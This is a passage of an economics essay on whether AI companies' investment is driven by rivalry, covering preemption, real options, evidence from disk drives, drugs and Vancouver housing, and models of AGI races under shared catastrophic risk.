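The 38% figure is about as close as anyone has come to measuring how much preemption increases investment in a real industry. It excludes hedging, because newcomers still enter in the simulation and established firms still have reason to protect themselves from them. But it rests on the strained assumption that newcomers act as if no established firm will make the new disks. Some may therefore enter and lose money, which real firms would learn to avoid. Igami's model also ignores differences in market share. And because engineers throughout the industry shared a technological roadmap, firms were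 deciding when to adopt the 3.5-inch disk, a known product, more than racing to discover a new one.

In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) found that disk drive makers trailing the leader innovated more. This fits Reinganum's model and is hard to reconcile with the idea that laggards give up. Lerner allowed for differences in technological opportunity, access to finance and firm turnover. The pattern was weaker where a firm made drives for its own computers or where many newcomers were entering, and in those cases rivalry with the leader probably mattered less. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) lists two other studies, by Khanna and by Czarnitzki and Kraft, in which challengers also had more incentive to innovate than defenders.

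A simpler reason for such results may be that copying a leader is easier than advancing the frontier. Goettler and Gordon built this into their 2011 model of the processor makers Intel and AMD, which *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* also describes. In the model, competition from AMD held research back. When they simulated Intel as a monopolist, research spending rose by $1.2 billion a quarter, more than doubling, and the speed of innovation rose from 59.9% to 62.4%.

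Intel had to persuade people who already owned a computer to buy a better one, and as a monopolist it could charge them more for the improvement. The model gives the opposite result when there is a steady flow of first-time buyers, with the monopolist innovating less than two competitors would. In a similar simulation of the car industry, Hashmi and Van Biesebroeck found that adding a manufacturer slowed innovation.

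These simulations give reason to doubt that more rivalry always means more spending. They do not yield a negative defensive share, because they change the number of competitors, whereas the defensive share is defined by keeping rivals in the market and freezing their technology.

### Drug research

Textbooks often explain patent races with two drug companies chasing the same molecule. In *Racing To Invest*, Cockburn and Henderson (1994) tested whether drug companies race like this, using confidential data from ten large firms over more than 17 years. Five were American and five European, and together they did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research, according to Cockburn's later account, *Racing to Invest – Patent Races in Pharmaceutical Research?* (1999). The companies broke down their spending by narrow research programme, such as one class of blood pressure drugs, so the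 economists could see whether a firm reacted when a rival spent more on the same problem.

Cockburn and Henderson found that drug companies' research spending mostly did not respond to their rivals' spending. Spending was only weakly correlated across firms, and the correlation disappeared once they accounted for scientific advances that would attract every firm at once, which they identified partly by tracking the hundred most cited life sciences papers each year. They found no correlation across firms in changes in spending or in unexpected spending. The best predictor of a programme's budget was its budget the year before.

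Cockburn and Henderson found that a company whose competitors were 10% more productive than average, measured by important patents per research dollar, was itself about 2% more productive. In a race for a single prize, a rival's success should have the opposite effect, because it leaves less to find. But there were many prizes to win, and firms seem to have learned from one another's discoveries.

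This is good evidence against a race in which firms match each other's spending dollar for dollar. It is weaker evidence against fear as a motive, because a company that always expects strong rivals may keep its budget permanently high without reacting to any particular move. Cockburn also notes that a race could be hard to detect if firms that fall behind give up, since one firm's increase would then coincide with another's cut. The study covers drug discovery, and firms may behave differently in the costlier work of testing drugs on patients.

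Drug research may not be typical either. In *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation*, Thompson and Kuhn (2017) developed a way to identify patent races across many fields and found that they are common, particularly in information technology. They also found that winners do more follow-on innovation, so winning does bring a lasting advantage in some fields.

### What an AI company would have to believe

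Gilbert and Newbery's result applies to Google only if its managers think early spending could keep rivals from developing frontier AI. That is hard to believe for today's models, since OpenAI and Anthropic already sell their own. Patents are unlikely to help much. Gilbert observes that they give little protection in many industries, although secrecy and large complementary investments can shut out some imitators. Contracts for scarce chips or electricity might also shut some out.

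Preemption makes more sense for a capability that nobody has yet. A manager might expect that the first company to automate AI research will improve its models so fast that nobody can catch up. The monopoly profit would then be far larger than the profits from sharing the market, and a small lead could decide which company gets it. An incumbent whose managers believe this might rationally spend most of what its business is worth to automate AI research a few months earlier.

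An incumbent that expects AI to ruin its old business, but doesn't know when, is closer to Reinganum's case. It has less reason to hurry than a start-up does, though the difference is small if success seems near. The hard disk makers held back to protect their old product, which shows that the replacement effect can persist with competitors already in the market. Alphabet doesn't appear to be holding back, since its capex is due to roughly double in 2026, though part of that money serves cloud customers and doesn't threaten search.

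A newcomer such as Anthropic has no older business to protect, so on Arrow's reasoning it has a stronger motive to invest than Google does. But it needs some confidence that it can stay close, because Google can pay for research out of its other profits. If the newcomer's managers thought Google could match every increase in spending and still finish first, they should give up, unless they also thought the company in second place could earn good profits.

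*Is AI like disk drives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the question of whether laggards in AI will try harder, as the disk makers did. A company that made denser disks could take customers from the leader straight away, and a company with a better AI model may be able to do the same where customers can easily switch models. But a disk did not help its maker design the next one. If AI models speed up their owners' research, a lead will tend to grow, and the laggards will be in a position more like the one in which Harris and Vickers expect them to quit.

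The drug results would apply to AI if laboratories learn much from one another's products and publications. A rival's breakthrough would then make a laboratory's own research more productive, and its managers would have less reason to fear coming second. This benefit shrinks as laboratories keep more of their work secret.

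## The option to wait and what rivalry does to it

In the patent auction, both firms knew what the patent would earn. A company building data centres in 2026 doesn't know what they will earn in 2028, but it would know more if it waited a year. Waiting therefore has value, which the company gives up by building now.

A company's chance to invest later is a real option. Weeds (2002), in *Real Options and Game Theory*, gives three conditions under which the option has value: the future is uncertain, the company cannot recover all its money if it changes its mind, and it can delay. Rivals threaten the last condition, because the opportunity may be gone by the time the company decides.

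### What waiting is worth

Suppose a project costs 100. In a year its owner will learn whether it is worth 170 or 50, which are equally likely. Suppose also, for simplicity, that money next year counts the same as money today and that the project earns nothing in the meantime.

The project is worth 110 on average, so investing now has an NPV of 10. A company that waits can invest only if the project turns out to be worth 170, which would gain it 70. The chance of that is 50%, so waiting has an NPV of 35, which is 25 more than investing now.

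The whole 25 comes from avoiding the bad outcome, in which a company that invested now would lose 50. In the good outcome, the company collects the 70 whether or not it waits. If the two possible values were 190 and 30, the NPV would still be 10, but waiting would be worth 45. Greater uncertainty therefore strengthens the case for delay even when the average stays the same.

An irreversible investment must therefore do better than break even. *Irreversible investment, real options, and competition* (Bulan, Mayer and Somerville, 2009) cites 1994 simulations by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck in which the price that justifies such an investment can be two to three times the price that would justify a reversible one. In practice, the option to wait may be worth much less than these simulations suggest. The paper also cites Quigg's study of Seattle, which put the option's value at about 6% of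 the value of undeveloped industrial land.

### How fear of a rival changes the sum

Let *h* be the chance that a rival takes the market during the year, leaving nothing for a company that waited. A company that has already invested keeps its customers. Waiting is now worth 35 × (1 − *h*), so investing immediately is better only if *h* exceeds about 0.71. The threshold is this high because a company that waits risks losing only the opportunity to invest, not anything it already has.

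A company with an established business has more to lose. If being beaten also costs it 40 in existing profit, waiting is worth 35 − 75*h*, and the threshold falls to one third.

If both possible values are 15 lower, at 155 and 35, the project is worth 95 on average and its NPV is minus 5. Without a rival, the company would wait. A rival reduces the value of waiting to 27.5 − 67.5*h*, which falls below minus 5 once *h* exceeds about 0.48. The company then does better to invest immediately, even though it pays 100 for a project worth 95 on average.

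This is defensive hedging in option terms. The company accepts an average loss of 5 and gives up its chance to learn more before investing, because it would otherwise risk losing 40 of the profit it already has. *Effects of Strategic Interactions on the Option Value of Waiting* (1999), which models two firms choosing when to invest, also finds that investing can be the best choice when the NPV is negative. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) applies models of this kind to advanced AI.

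In general, if *N* is the NPV of investing now, *W* the value of waiting without a rival and *L* the existing profit at risk, the company should invest now when

*h* > (*W* − *N*) / (*W* + *L*)

| Possible values next year | *N* | *W* | *L* | Invest now if *h* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 or 50 | 10 | 35 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 170 or 50 | 10 | 35 | 40 | 0.33 |
| 190 or 30 | 10 | 45 | 40 | 0.41 |
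| 155 or 35 | −5 | 27.5 | 40 | 0.48 |

The figure of minus 5 comes from treating the company's existing profit as safe, which is the baseline error described earlier. If *h* is 0.6, waiting is worth minus 13, so investing leaves the company 8 better off than waiting.

The example makes investing look safer than it usually is, because a rival that arrives may take some customers even from a company that has invested. If that loss is 20, the threshold in the last row rises from 0.48 to 0.68, so a hedge that protects badly is worth buying only when the threat is very likely.

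If the company in the last row had a guarantee that its rival would not advance, it would spend nothing this year but would still build next year if the project turned out to be worth 155. The guarantee therefore removes all of this year's spending of 100 but only half of the average spending over two years. The defensive share is 100% when measured over this year and 50% when measured over both years, so an estimate needs to specify the period it covers.

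### Rivals that wait together

So far *h* has been a fixed number, but a rival also decides when to move, and it may be waiting to see what the company does. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, studied two firms that can each start research towards the same patent, whose value rises and falls unpredictably. Once a firm starts, its discovery may come at any time, and only the first to succeed gets the patent. Starting first therefore improves a firm's chances but does not guarantee that it wins.

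While neither firm is doing research, waiting is safe. Once one starts, it might make the discovery any day, so the other has less reason to wait and soon joins in. A firm that foresees this may put off starting because it would gain only a short head start. Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners, who stay in a pack for most of the race because if one sprints early, the others will too.

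The model has two kinds of outcome. In one, a firm starts early and its rival follows later. In the other, both firms wait longer than a firm without a rival would, then start together in a burst of research. Joint delay is more likely when the patent's value is very uncertain and less likely when discoveries come quickly, since even a short head start may then decide the race.

Weeds later calculated this for research that costs 100. The table shows the combined value of the two firms' opportunities when investing would just break even, so all of that value comes from being able to wait.

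| Yearly rate of discovery | Yearly volatility of the patent's value | One firm owns both opportunities | Two rivals own one each | What the rivals do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 40 | 12 | One moves early |
| 20% | 25% | 40 | 5 | One moves early |
| 50% | 25% | 40 | 1 | One moves early |
| 10% | 35% | 51 | 47 | Both delay |

In the first three rows, rivalry destroys between 70% and 97% of the value of waiting. In the last row, it destroys only 7%.

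Even where both firms can delay together, one may start early purely because it fears that the other will. Weeds shows that this is also an equilibrium, though both firms would be better off waiting, as in the assurance game.

During a joint delay, fear of a rival reduces spending. Each firm holds back because it doesn't want to set off a race, and would begin its research sooner if it were sure its rival would never start. Each firm's defensive share would therefore be negative, and each would spend more if its rival promised restraint.

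The five companies' combined capital spending looks a little like this pattern. According to Wachter and Wachter, it stayed flat in 2023, then rose by 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025. But companies would also start spending together if they all learned at the same time that customers wanted AI, as they did when ChatGPT was released in late 2022. The burst alone is therefore poor evidence that they had been holding back out of fear.

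Established firms have more reason to wait together than newcomers do. *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty* (Huisman, Kort and colleagues, 2004) compares two firms that could enter a new market with two that already earn profits and could improve their products. In the paper's examples, the first firm enters the new market when an index of demand reaches 6.26. With the same costs and profits after investing, the two established firms do best to wait until the index reaches 24.63, because investing would partly replace profits they already earn.

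This restraint is fragile. If being first is profitable enough, one firm will move early however uncertain the future is. Joint delay also requires the two firms to have similar costs, because a firm with a clear cost advantage would rather go ahead alone. A start-up with no existing profit has no reason to wait, so a new entrant such as OpenAI could end a joint delay among established companies.

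### Overbuilding

Huisman and colleagues also show how two sensible firms can both build when there is room for only one. In their new-market example, with demand at 8, a firm that invests alone can expect a value of about 39 after costs, and one that lets its rival go first can expect 28. If both invest at once, each gets only 14. Because the firms are identical, nothing determines which should lead. In equilibrium, each invests with a probability of about 45%, and the chance that both do is a little over one in four. In other cases, such a mistake results in a negative NPV.

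The firms would struggle to prevent this by talking beforehand. Neither would accept second place without payment, and the follower could not rely on the leader to pay once the leader had built. Such a deal would also be illegal.

In 1996, Steven Grenadier described another way overbuilding can happen, using a model of two people who own competing building plots. When demand is high, neither can get a head start, because the other would build immediately in response, so both wait for prices to rise further. If demand then falls far enough, the second owner would no longer respond immediately, and a head start becomes possible. Each then builds for fear that the other will build first, so both end up building in a falling market, which might look irrational to an outsider.

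AI companies could panic in this way only if they had been holding back, and they are not now. They are more at risk of the kind of mistake Huisman and colleagues describe, because they must order chips and sign leases before they know how much computing power their rivals will add.

### Evidence from Vancouver

Bulan and colleagues tested whether competition erodes the value of waiting, using data on 1,214 blocks of flats built in Vancouver between 1979 and 1998. For each one, they measured how unpredictable local prices were and how many nearby sites would also get new flats within four years.

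When the volatility of returns rose by one standard deviation, developers facing the average level of competition, 23 sites within a kilometre, were 13% less likely to build at any given time. With 50% more competitors, they were only 9% less likely. For the 5% of projects facing the most competition, volatility had almost no effect. The number of competitors made no clear difference by itself.

Small developers are less likely to avoid volatile markets when they face more competition, because competition reduces the value of the option to wait. Dislike of risk might also lead them to avoid these markets, but it alone does not explain why competition weakens the effect, since they would dislike risk just as much with many competitors nearby.

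The difference between 13% and 9% is significant only at the 10% level, although versions that count all future projects give stronger results. Most developers also set up a separate company for each project, so Bulan and colleagues couldn't tell which developer owned which project, and some of the supposed competitors may have had the same owner.

There is also some support for Grenadier's panic. At a given price level, developers were more likely to build when they could expect prices to fall faster, and also when they could expect them to rise faster.

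The study offers little evidence about hedging, however. A developer with an empty plot risks losing a chance to sell flats, but usually has no large existing business that a neighbour's building could ruin. This resembles the first row of the threshold table, where *L* is zero. If competition can hurry developers with so little to lose, it should have a stronger effect on a company defending a large existing profit. But AI has far fewer competitors than Vancouver property.

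### When uncertainty is a reason to spend

An early investment can also create an option. Suppose a company can spend 10 on a research team now, which will let it enter a new market next year for another 100. If the market is certain to be worth 100, the team is a waste of money. If the market is equally likely to be worth 150 or 50, the company can enter in the good case and stay out in the bad one, so the team is worth 25. If the values are 170 and 30, the team is worth 35. Economists call such a team a *growth option*, and greater uncertainty makes it more valuable.

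If a company could hire a team next year and do just as well, it should wait. The advantage of moving early is central to Kulatilaka and Perotti's model in *Strategic Growth Options* (1998). Investing early lets a firm in the model win a larger share of a growing market, either because rivals stay out or because they leave it more room. More uncertainty leads to more early investment if this advantage is strong, and to less if it is weak.

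A growth option that the company would put off buying if its rivals stopped belongs in the defensive share, even when it funds a team meant to win a new market. The same was true of the catch-up team described earlier.

Kulatilaka and Perotti also found that systematic risk discourages growth options. This risk affects the whole economy, so investors cannot escape it by spreading their money across companies, and they demand a higher return for bearing it. AI may be increasing this risk. In Wachter and Wachter's model, uncertainty about how far AI will transform the economy raises the extra return investors demand from shares by about three percentage points.

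### Options and commitments in a data centre

A company building a data centre makes several decisions, and some leave it more freedom than others.

| Asset | What the company can still choose | What it cannot easily undo |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Whether and when to build, or whether to sell | Any fall in the land's price |
| Power contract | When to install equipment | Minimum payments, if the contract has them |
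| Signed lease that has not started | Which chips to install | The rent, unless the contract allows an exit |
| Finished building | Which chips to install and for what work | Most of the construction cost |
| Installed chips | Which customers and models to serve | The value that chips lose with age |

Wachter and Wachter found that the value of Microsoft's leases that had not yet started rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, with start dates spread over fiscal years 2026 to 2031. Microsoft has the option to choose the chips for these buildings years from now, when it knows more about demand, but it has already signed the leases and is mostly committed to paying for the space.

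Building in stages can be a much cheaper hedge than building everything at once. In the earlier example of a project worth either 155 or 35, suppose the company can spend 10 of the 100 on land and power now and decide next year whether to spend the other 90. If the site alone is enough to keep the company's customers from leaving, this plan is worth 22.5, compared with minus 5 for building everything now. It also beats doing nothing if *h* is above about 7%. A threat far too small to justify a full data centre can therefore justify securing land and power.

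But customers may not wait while the company fills an empty site with chips. If a rival could take those customers within months, only chips that are already running would protect the business.

Chips are an expensive form of protection because they lose value whether or not anyone uses them. If $100 of equipment earns only $20 in its first year, instead of the $40 or so it needs to break even, buying it a year early has cost the company $20. That $20 is worth paying as insurance if waiting would carry, say, a 10% chance of losing business worth more than $200.

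The prospect of better chips is another reason to wait. Huisman and colleagues model two firms that can each invest only once, either in today's technology or in a better one that will arrive at an unknown date. If the better technology is likely to arrive late, both firms tend to buy the old one. If it is likely to arrive fairly soon, the firm that buys second does better, because the first is stuck with inferior equipment. If it is likely to arrive very soon, neither firm buys until it does, and the race begins then. AI companies buy chips every year, so an early purchase doesn't lock them in as firmly as it does in the model.

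The case for waiting is also weak if customers are already queuing, as Microsoft has told investors they are. Chips that a company can rent out in full from the first day may pay for themselves before they become outdated. Waiting makes more sense for capacity that a company builds ahead of demand.

Axios' *What AI's spending boom is really buying* argues that none of this spending should be treated as lost if AI disappoints. Companies could use the data centres and chips for other computing work, just as people used the same kind of chip for video games and Bitcoin before the AI boom. Axios calls this ability to reuse equipment a hedge, but it protects companies against AI failing rather than against a rival succeeding.

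Other uses make it easier to justify building now. If they raised the bad outcome in the original example from 50 to 80, a company with 40 of existing profit at risk would invest once *h* exceeded 0.13, instead of 0.33. But if AI disappointed everyone at once, many companies would try to sell or reuse the same equipment, and 80 would probably be too optimistic.

A company that feared only a slow-moving rival would do better to hold land and power contracts than to buy chips. Very large chip orders suggest that managers either have customers ready to pay or think they could quickly lose the ones they have.

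## Racing at an expected loss when a disaster would be shared

In the models so far, a company that spends too much on AI loses only its own money. But advanced AI might also cause a disaster that hurts everyone, no matter who built the system, for example if its developers lost control of it. Judging by several recent models, this danger may not make rivals cautious, and rational developers might go ahead even when they expect to lose by doing so.

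The prize in these models is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all intellectual work as well as people can. In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how much caution research teams would give up to reach it first. As Abraham and colleagues point out, that model left out why the teams invest in the race at all. The newer models are meant to explain this.

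### Why the size of the disaster drops out

Tan makes the starkest version of the argument. Two developers can each deploy AGI, and the race ends when one of them does. With probability *p* the system is safe and creates a prize worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a disaster, which costs each developer *D*. The leader also pays *I* to deploy. The expected payoffs are

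Leader: (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*

Tan assumes that a disaster is equally likely whoever leads, that it harms a developer equally whether the developer leads or follows, and that a developer that does not lead must follow. The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − *p*)*D*, therefore appears in both payoffs and cancels when a developer compares them. Leading is better whenever (1 − 2*S*)*pV* exceeds *I*, however bad the disaster would be.

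Suppose that *I* is 10, *p* is 0.8, *S* is 0.1 and *D* is 200. Leading beats following once the prize exceeds 15.6. But the leader bears an expected disaster cost of 40, so it expects to gain from deploying only if the prize exceeds 69.4. If the prize is between these values, a developer deploys at an expected loss. With a prize of 50, for example, the leader expects to lose 14 and the follower 36.

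Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If *D* doubles to 400, the range still starts at 15.6 but now extends to 125, so a worse disaster widens it.

The condition that Tan prints for the range to exist contains *V* and does not follow from the two thresholds. The correct condition comes from requiring the first threshold to be lower than the second:

*I* / [(1 − 2*S*)*p*] < [*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*] / [(1 − *S*)*p*]

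Multiplying out and cancelling terms leaves

*D* > *IS* / [(1 − 2*S*)(1 − *p*)]

This holds as long as the follower gets less than half the prize. In the example, *D* only has to exceed 6.25, and if the follower gets nothing, a disaster of any size is enough. Tan's conclusion still holds despite the slip, because the correct condition is very easy to meet.

Even a developer that waited until the prize reached 69.4 would deploy earlier than is best for the two developers combined, because it would count its own expected loss of 40 from a disaster but ignore its rival's. When both losses are counted, deployment is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 112.5.

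### What happens if both hold back

Tan compares leading with following but leaves out the possibility that neither developer deploys. There would be no prize and no disaster, and each would get zero. The table adds this possibility for a prize of 50, on the assumption that if both try to deploy, each is equally likely to be first and only the first pays the 10.

| One developer's expected payoff | Rival holds back | Rival tries to deploy |
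|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 0 | −36 |
| Tries to deploy | −14 | −25 |

This is an assurance game. A developer that expects its rival to deploy should try to deploy first, as Tan argues, but one that trusts its rival to hold back should hold back too. A larger disaster now favours restraint. If *D* were only 20, each developer would gain 22 by deploying alone, and would do so even if it trusted the other completely.

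Tan contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff, where the prospect of a worse war deters a first strike because a country that waits survives. But that country survives only if its enemy also waits. Much of the contrast therefore comes from Tan's assumption that each side in the AGI race should take the other's acceleration as given, and less from the nature of the disaster. Tan defends this assumption by saying that the race is already under way.

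If that is right, developers spend on deployment entirely because of their rivals. A developer that was sure its rival would never deploy would keep its 10 and avoid the danger. By the earlier definitions, its defensive share is 100%, although the motive is preemption, since deploying helps only the developer that deploys first.

Mutual restraint may also be hard to maintain as the prize grows. Suppose both developers know that the prize will eventually pass 69.4, the point at which the leader breaks even and the follower expects to lose about 34. Each would rather deploy slightly earlier at a small loss than be the follower, so the deployment date moves earlier, as in the preemption example, until the prize is only 15.6. The developers can avoid this only if the prize stays small or they have an agreement that holds even when breaking it is profitable.

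They would gain a great deal from such an agreement. With a prize of 50, if both waited until the chance of a safe system was 99%, the leader could expect to gain 33 and the follower 3, so even coming second after a long wait would be better than leading now.

Abraham and colleagues include mutual restraint from the start, which is the main reason their conclusion is less bleak. In the earlier example of their model, restraint is stable if the shared cost *c* exceeds 20, the value of a better chance of coming first, (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). In both papers, a shared cost cannot deter a country whose rival is already accelerating. They differ on whether a country can expect its rival to hold back.

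Income earned along the way can upset this balance. In another version of their model, each country chooses a programme and keeps to it until AGI arrives, earning some return in every round before then. Let *a* be the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, *C* a country's return per round when both hold back, and *F* its return when it alone accelerates. Restraint is stable if

[*a* / (1 − *a*)] × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*

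If *a* is 10% and accelerating alone brings in an extra 5 per round, the shared cost must exceed 65, instead of 20, to make restraint stable. This is a serious obstacle to restraint among companies, because a better model can win customers long before anyone builds AGI.

### How far a race goes before it stops

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each decide when to stop improving their technology for good. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A disaster would end both firms' profits, but it can happen only while the more advanced technology is still improving.

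A firm in this position compares how much another year of development would raise its profits with the risk that it would end them. If the gain is 10%, the firm should continue at a 5% risk but stop once the risk reaches 10%.

How much a firm gains from continuing depends on how close its rival is. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if firms see each other's decisions immediately, the leading technology gets at least as far as a monopolist would take it. It never gets further than a firm would take it if that firm were level with its rival and believed the rival was about to stop. The upper limit exists because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too.

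One of their examples shows how far apart these limits can be. Better technology raises a firm's profit at a rate of 30% a year, and the customers it wins add another 50 points if the firms are level, or less if the rival is far behind. The yearly rate of disaster starts at 20% and grows by about half each year. If both firms start from zero, the monopolist's limit comes after 1.9 years and the upper limit after 3.5. The chance that a disaster has happened is about 44% by the first limit and 78% by the second.

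Even the monopolist takes an enormous risk, because it loses only its future profits in a disaster. For the same reason, the value of racing is never negative in Fudenberg and Koh's model, though it can be in Tan's. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms' loss from racing is the difference between what they could have earned by stopping together and what they earn by racing.

The rule changes if the danger continues after firms stop, for example because a dangerous system remains in use. A firm should then continue if its profit growth exceeds the yearly increase in risk divided by the sum of the risk and the discount rate. Suppose that another year of development raises profits by 5% and the yearly risk by two percentage points, and that the discount rate is 10%. If the risk is already 20% a year, the firm should stop, because 2/30 is more than 5%. If the risk is 50%, 2/60 is less than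 5% and the firm should continue, because it has so little expected future left to lose that the added risk hardly matters to it.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can slow down, pause and restart development. Safety research advances at a constant speed, and there is danger only while the leading technology is ahead of it. In a hypothetical example, a firm developing at full speed raises its own profit by 40% a year and lowers its rival's by 35%, while safety research advances at half that speed. Each firm's profit grows by 5% a year if both race and by 2.5% if both keep pace with safety research.

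| Yearly risk of disaster while technology is ahead of safety research | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | Both firms racing |
| 2.5% to 20% | Both racing, or both keeping pace with safety research |
| Above 20% | Both keeping pace with safety research |

The table covers firms whose technology starts level with safety research and that react only to each other's current position. If the risk of disaster is below 2.5%, the extra growth from racing is worth the risk. The 20% is the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone. If the risk is above 20%, a leading firm gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does, because until the rival catches up, the leader alone determines how far technology is ahead of safety research.

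More danger therefore makes restraint easier in this model, the opposite of Tan's result. The results differ because a firm here can reduce the danger by slowing down, at least for a time. Fudenberg and Koh add that restraint would be easier still if firms also counted the losses to society. Those losses make no difference in Tan's comparison of leading and following.

### More developers

When many developers are racing, one dropping out changes the danger very little. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a disaster when it arrives. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

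Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose the prize is 100, a disaster would cost every firm 200, and the chance of disaster is 32% with three firms and 34% with four. For the firm that succeeds, AGI is worth 4 on average in a race of three and minus 2 in a race of four. If one of the four drops out while the others continue, it expects to lose 64, but if it stays and has a one-in-four chance of winning, it expects to lose 51.5. It should stay, although all four would be better off if nobody raced.

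Dziuda gave the same reason in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school: a catastrophe would affect the firms whether or not they took part in the race, so they may as well try to win. The argument weakens if one firm's departure makes the race much safer. If the danger fell from 34% to 25% when the fourth firm left, that firm's expected loss would be 50, less than if it stayed, so it should leave.

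Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the effect on danger reverses once the number of firms passes the critical number. UChicago Harris explains that with few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure how much of the speed of frontier AI development comes from rivalry. It models a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Finishing earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a disaster would destroy what every laboratory stands to gain.

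| Three laboratories | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing for the prize | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Choosing separately, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Following the common rule that is best for them jointly | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the contest for the prize to be just strong enough that laboratories would choose 50%. The model can therefore be used to work out what would have to be true if laboratories raced this fast, but it isn't evidence that they will.

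Gan finds two reasons for a laboratory to go faster than the common rule: it bears only part of the danger that its speed adds, and it can take the prize from the others by finishing sooner. Removing the prize for speed while laboratories still count only their part of the danger eliminates 91% of the difference in disaster risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it when they already count all the danger they add eliminates only 39%. The average of the two figures is 65%, or 44% if the chance of disaster at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Because the two reasons reinforce each other, rivalry's contribution can't be given as a single percentage.

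Another of Gan's calculations comes closer to measuring the defensive share. If one of the three laboratories almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% of computing power to 35%. This is a 30% reduction in response to one rival, though Gan chose the strength of the contest to fit the scenario. The defensive share could be larger, because measuring it would require both rivals to stop.

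Adding laboratories also speeds up Gan's race. When there are two laboratories, they spend 11% of their computing power on capability research. This rises to 50% with three and 95% with four, the maximum the model allows. Each new laboratory brings its own computing power, whereas in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues it takes a share of a fixed total. The result holds under both assumptions, which makes it stronger. But Gan also finds that if each laboratory adds a fixed amount of danger, adding laboratories can slow each one down even as the total danger rises.

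The two papers differ on how competitors respond when one firm slows down. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors should slow down too if the firm's commitment is credible. Gan finds that the response depends on the size of the prize. With three laboratories, a small slowdown by one leads the others to slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what a laboratory would have without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

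### If second place is worth something

Tan sets the follower's share close to zero because the first developer of AGI might dominate every other field, including the military. The table shows how the example changes if the follower gets a larger share.

| Follower's share of the prize | Leading beats following if the prize exceeds | Deploying has a positive expected value if the prize exceeds |
|---|---|---|
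| 0 | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| 10% | 15.6 | 69.4 |
| 30% | 31.3 | 89.3 |
| 4/9 | 112.5 | 112.5 |

With a share of 4/9, nobody deploys at an expected loss any more. Second place is clearly worth something with today's AI models. Whether that would hold for AGI depends on how quickly it could improve itself and how easily others could copy it. Abraham and colleagues note that a follower might even benefit from the leader's efforts, which would weaken the reason to race.

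Laboratories can race too fast even without a winner-takes-all prize. In Gan's model, a laboratory a year ahead of two equal rivals wins the prize only 55% of the time, yet this advantage still leads laboratories to use half of their computing power for capability research. If the contest were half as sensitive to a head start, they would use 8% of it, the takeoff would last 29 months and the chance of disaster would be 49%.

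### If rivals can see each other's progress

A firm that stops first is exposed until its rival notices. *Racing to Ruin* gives a second example in which the rate of disaster is one a year, so a race lasts a year on average. Stopping together is worth 10 years of current profit to each firm, and racing until disaster is worth 1.2 years. A firm that stops gets 0.7 years if its rival never notices.

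Both firms gain so much from stopping together that neither needs to notice quickly when the other stops. If both firms are known to be rational, racing forever can be an equilibrium only if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped. With faster detection, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping. They may still overshoot the upper limit, since each wants the other to stop first, but the average overshoot shrinks towards zero as detection gets faster.

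In the same example, the three levels of trust described earlier can be expressed as probabilities. When detection takes two years on average, the firms always race to disaster if each thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that the other is rational, rather than a type that never stops. Between 9% and 17%, they may stop together at the start or race to disaster. Above 17%, a firm may be willing to stop first. At 50%, two rational firms race forever at most about 4% of the time.

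A firm needs much less trust in its rivals here than in the earlier example with two firms and an existing business, where it had to be 75% sure that its rival would hold back. Racing here destroys almost everything the firms have, so even a small chance of stopping the race is worth taking.

Faster detection can also do harm. If firms plan to stop together, each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and it loses little by doing so when detection is fast. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that the other is rational. Stopping together can work if detection takes longer than about two years and four months. With faster detection it fails, and the firms always race to disaster unless detection takes less than about seven months, at which point stopping first becomes worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring between very distrustful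 rivals could therefore leave them worse off.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden capabilities, a new AI model affects profits and danger only when its developer deploys it, after a fixed delay. With the figures from the table on safety research, and a 4% yearly risk when technology is ahead of safety research, firms can keep to the pace of that research only if the delay is at most about 13 months. With a 10% risk, the limit is a little over five years. Secrecy does the most damage when the danger is just large enough to make restraint worthwhile, because firms then have little to lose by cheating.

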